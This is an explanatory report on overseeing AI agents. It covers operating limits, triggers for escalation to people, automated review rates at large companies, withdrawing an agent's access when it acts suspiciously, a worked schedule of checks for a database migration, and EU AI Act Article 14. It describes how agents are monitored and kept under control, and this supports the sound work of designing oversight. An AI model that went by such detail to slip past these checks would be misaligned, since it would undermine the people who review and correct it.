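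Operating limits are bounds, set in advance, within which an agent may act without asking. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) puts them in a written specification of what the agents may do, which tools and data they may use, and where a person must review the work. Software outside the agents enforces the specification, so the limits don't depend on the agents' self-restraint. Tomašev and colleagues would make such limits quite specific, for instance by letting an agent read certain rows of a database but not change any. An agent that passes part of its work to another agent should hand over only the permissions that part needs. Operating limits need regular maintenance, as the limits on trading algorithms do.

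Singapore's guidance for companies suggests four reasons for making an agent stop and ask a person: the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, the agent is behaving unusually, or the user has set a boundary. Companies can list high-stakes and irreversible actions before work starts. Unusual behaviour needs a trigger that software can detect.

Tomašev and colleagues list many possible triggers. An agent may exceed its budget, make slow progress, stop responding or produce work that fails a test. An outside service may also break down or become more expensive. They base the response mainly on whether the damage is reversible. Software can reassign a failed task automatically if the failure is easy to undo, but an irreversible, high-stakes failure should stop the work or go to a person. They warn that sensitive triggers can make a system unstable, with a task passed repeatedly between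 agents barely suited to it, and suggest waiting periods to prevent this.

At large companies, automated review is often the last check. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's reports that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 runs by the company's internal coding agents went to further review. So when automated review misses something, a person is very unlikely to catch it.

For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues would grant access only while the agent needs it and only for that task, and would have software withdraw it at once if the agent behaves suspiciously. Withdrawing access need not erase what the agent has learned. Zhu and Cai treat an agent's memory of a task separately from its authority to act, so an agent could resume a project a month later without having kept the passwords.

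### How much should a good record count?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, combines many of these methods in a companion report on managing agents. Because people cannot approve every action on a long task, its Principle 10 calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Oversight can include approvals, monitoring, batch reviews and supervision by other AI systems. Companies can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

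Earned autonomy makes sense for work the agent has done many times, but much less for rare, serious actions. An agent that converts 300 batches of records without a failure could still have a true failure rate of 1%. Its record is also almost no evidence that it will recognise when it shouldn't delete a database, because it has never had to. The company should relax approvals for converting records but still require approval before the deletion.

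Neither the Consensus nor the DeepMind framework measures how well its recommendations work together. Both are useful lists of options, but the evidence for particular checks comes from elsewhere.

### Where would the checks go in the database migration?

Suppose a competent freelancer would need 80 hours to move the boiler company's records, and the agent has a 16-hour horizon. A review after every 3.4 hours of work would mean about 24 reviews of 15 minutes each, or six hours of the manager's time. The schedule in the table takes about the same amount of time, but its reviews come at points chosen for their consequences. The days and limits in the table are examples.

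| When | Check | Manager's time | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | Approve the plan, including which records to keep and how to merge customers | 1 hour | The manager knows what the business needs |
| Before work starts | Set limits: no changes to the old database, and $500 in total for test servers | 30 minutes | A total also catches many small rentals |
| Day 2 | Choose a vendor before the agent builds on any vendor's system | 1 hour | Later work would make switching expensive |
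| Day 4 | Inspect sample records before other programs use the new layout | 1 hour | The layout is still easy to change |
| Day 6 | Review more converted records | 30 minutes | Some errors set off no trigger |
| Throughout | Let software review every action | None | There are too many for a person |
| Throughout | Answer the agent if it merges more than 1,000 customers, finds that totals don't match or wants to change the plan | About 1 hour | These are signs that an assumption has failed |
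| Day 9 | Grant access to the real records in the new database for two days | 15 minutes | A mistake has less time to reach them |
| Day 11 | Approve the switch after an engineer has restored the old system from a backup | 30 minutes | Going back must be possible |
| Day 12 | Check the first day's bookings | 15 minutes | Going back is still fairly easy |
| 90 days after the switch | Have a person delete the old copy | 15 minutes | The response window was one second and is now 90 days |

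The manager spends a total of six and a quarter hours, nearly three-fifths of it by the end of day 4, partly because the early work is shorter and partly because the choices of vendor and layout get harder to reverse every day. This agrees with Luo and Ding's advice except for the last three checks, which come late because the actions they protect against happen late in the task.

The agent never gets permission to delete the old database. Having it request approval would be simpler, but the manager might approve out of habit, and the company gains almost nothing by delegating a job that takes a person a few minutes. The company does have to pay for 90 days of storage for a server it no longer uses.

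The manager knows the customers, but should do the day 4 inspection with an engineer who can explain which other programs will depend on the layout. If they miss a problem then, the later checks probably won't reveal it, because it may take years to cause trouble.

### What does EU law require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include those used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that helped a boiler company hire engineers would probably count as high-risk, but one that moved the company's customer records probably would not.

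The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and detect anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency called automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
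- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or something similar.

These abilities must be "appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border control, migration and asylum.

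None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need were not ready. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

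### Would approving only the plan be enough?

Approving a plan would probably not satisfy Article 14 if the person could not intervene afterwards. Suppose a manager approves an agent's plan to rank job applicants by experience, and the agent then treats every career break as a lack of experience. The plan was reasonable, but the fault appears only when the agent carries it out. To meet the requirement, the manager would need some way to notice the pattern, reverse the rankings and stop the agent.

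But Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every action. A manager could approve the plan, receive an alert when the agent rejects an unusual share of one group, and have time to reverse those rejections before any letters go out. This arrangement would have a much better chance of complying. The exception is remote identification, which requires two separate confirmations that plan approval could never replace.

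Article 14 mainly governs what the developer builds, so a system could meet it even if the manager never looked at an alert. Other parts of the Act put duties on the companies that use these systems. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on developers does too little to address how a system's design and the setting where it is used cause people to rely on it too much. Even if a developer warns a manager about automation bias, it cannot give that manager more than ten minutes to review 2,000 applicants.
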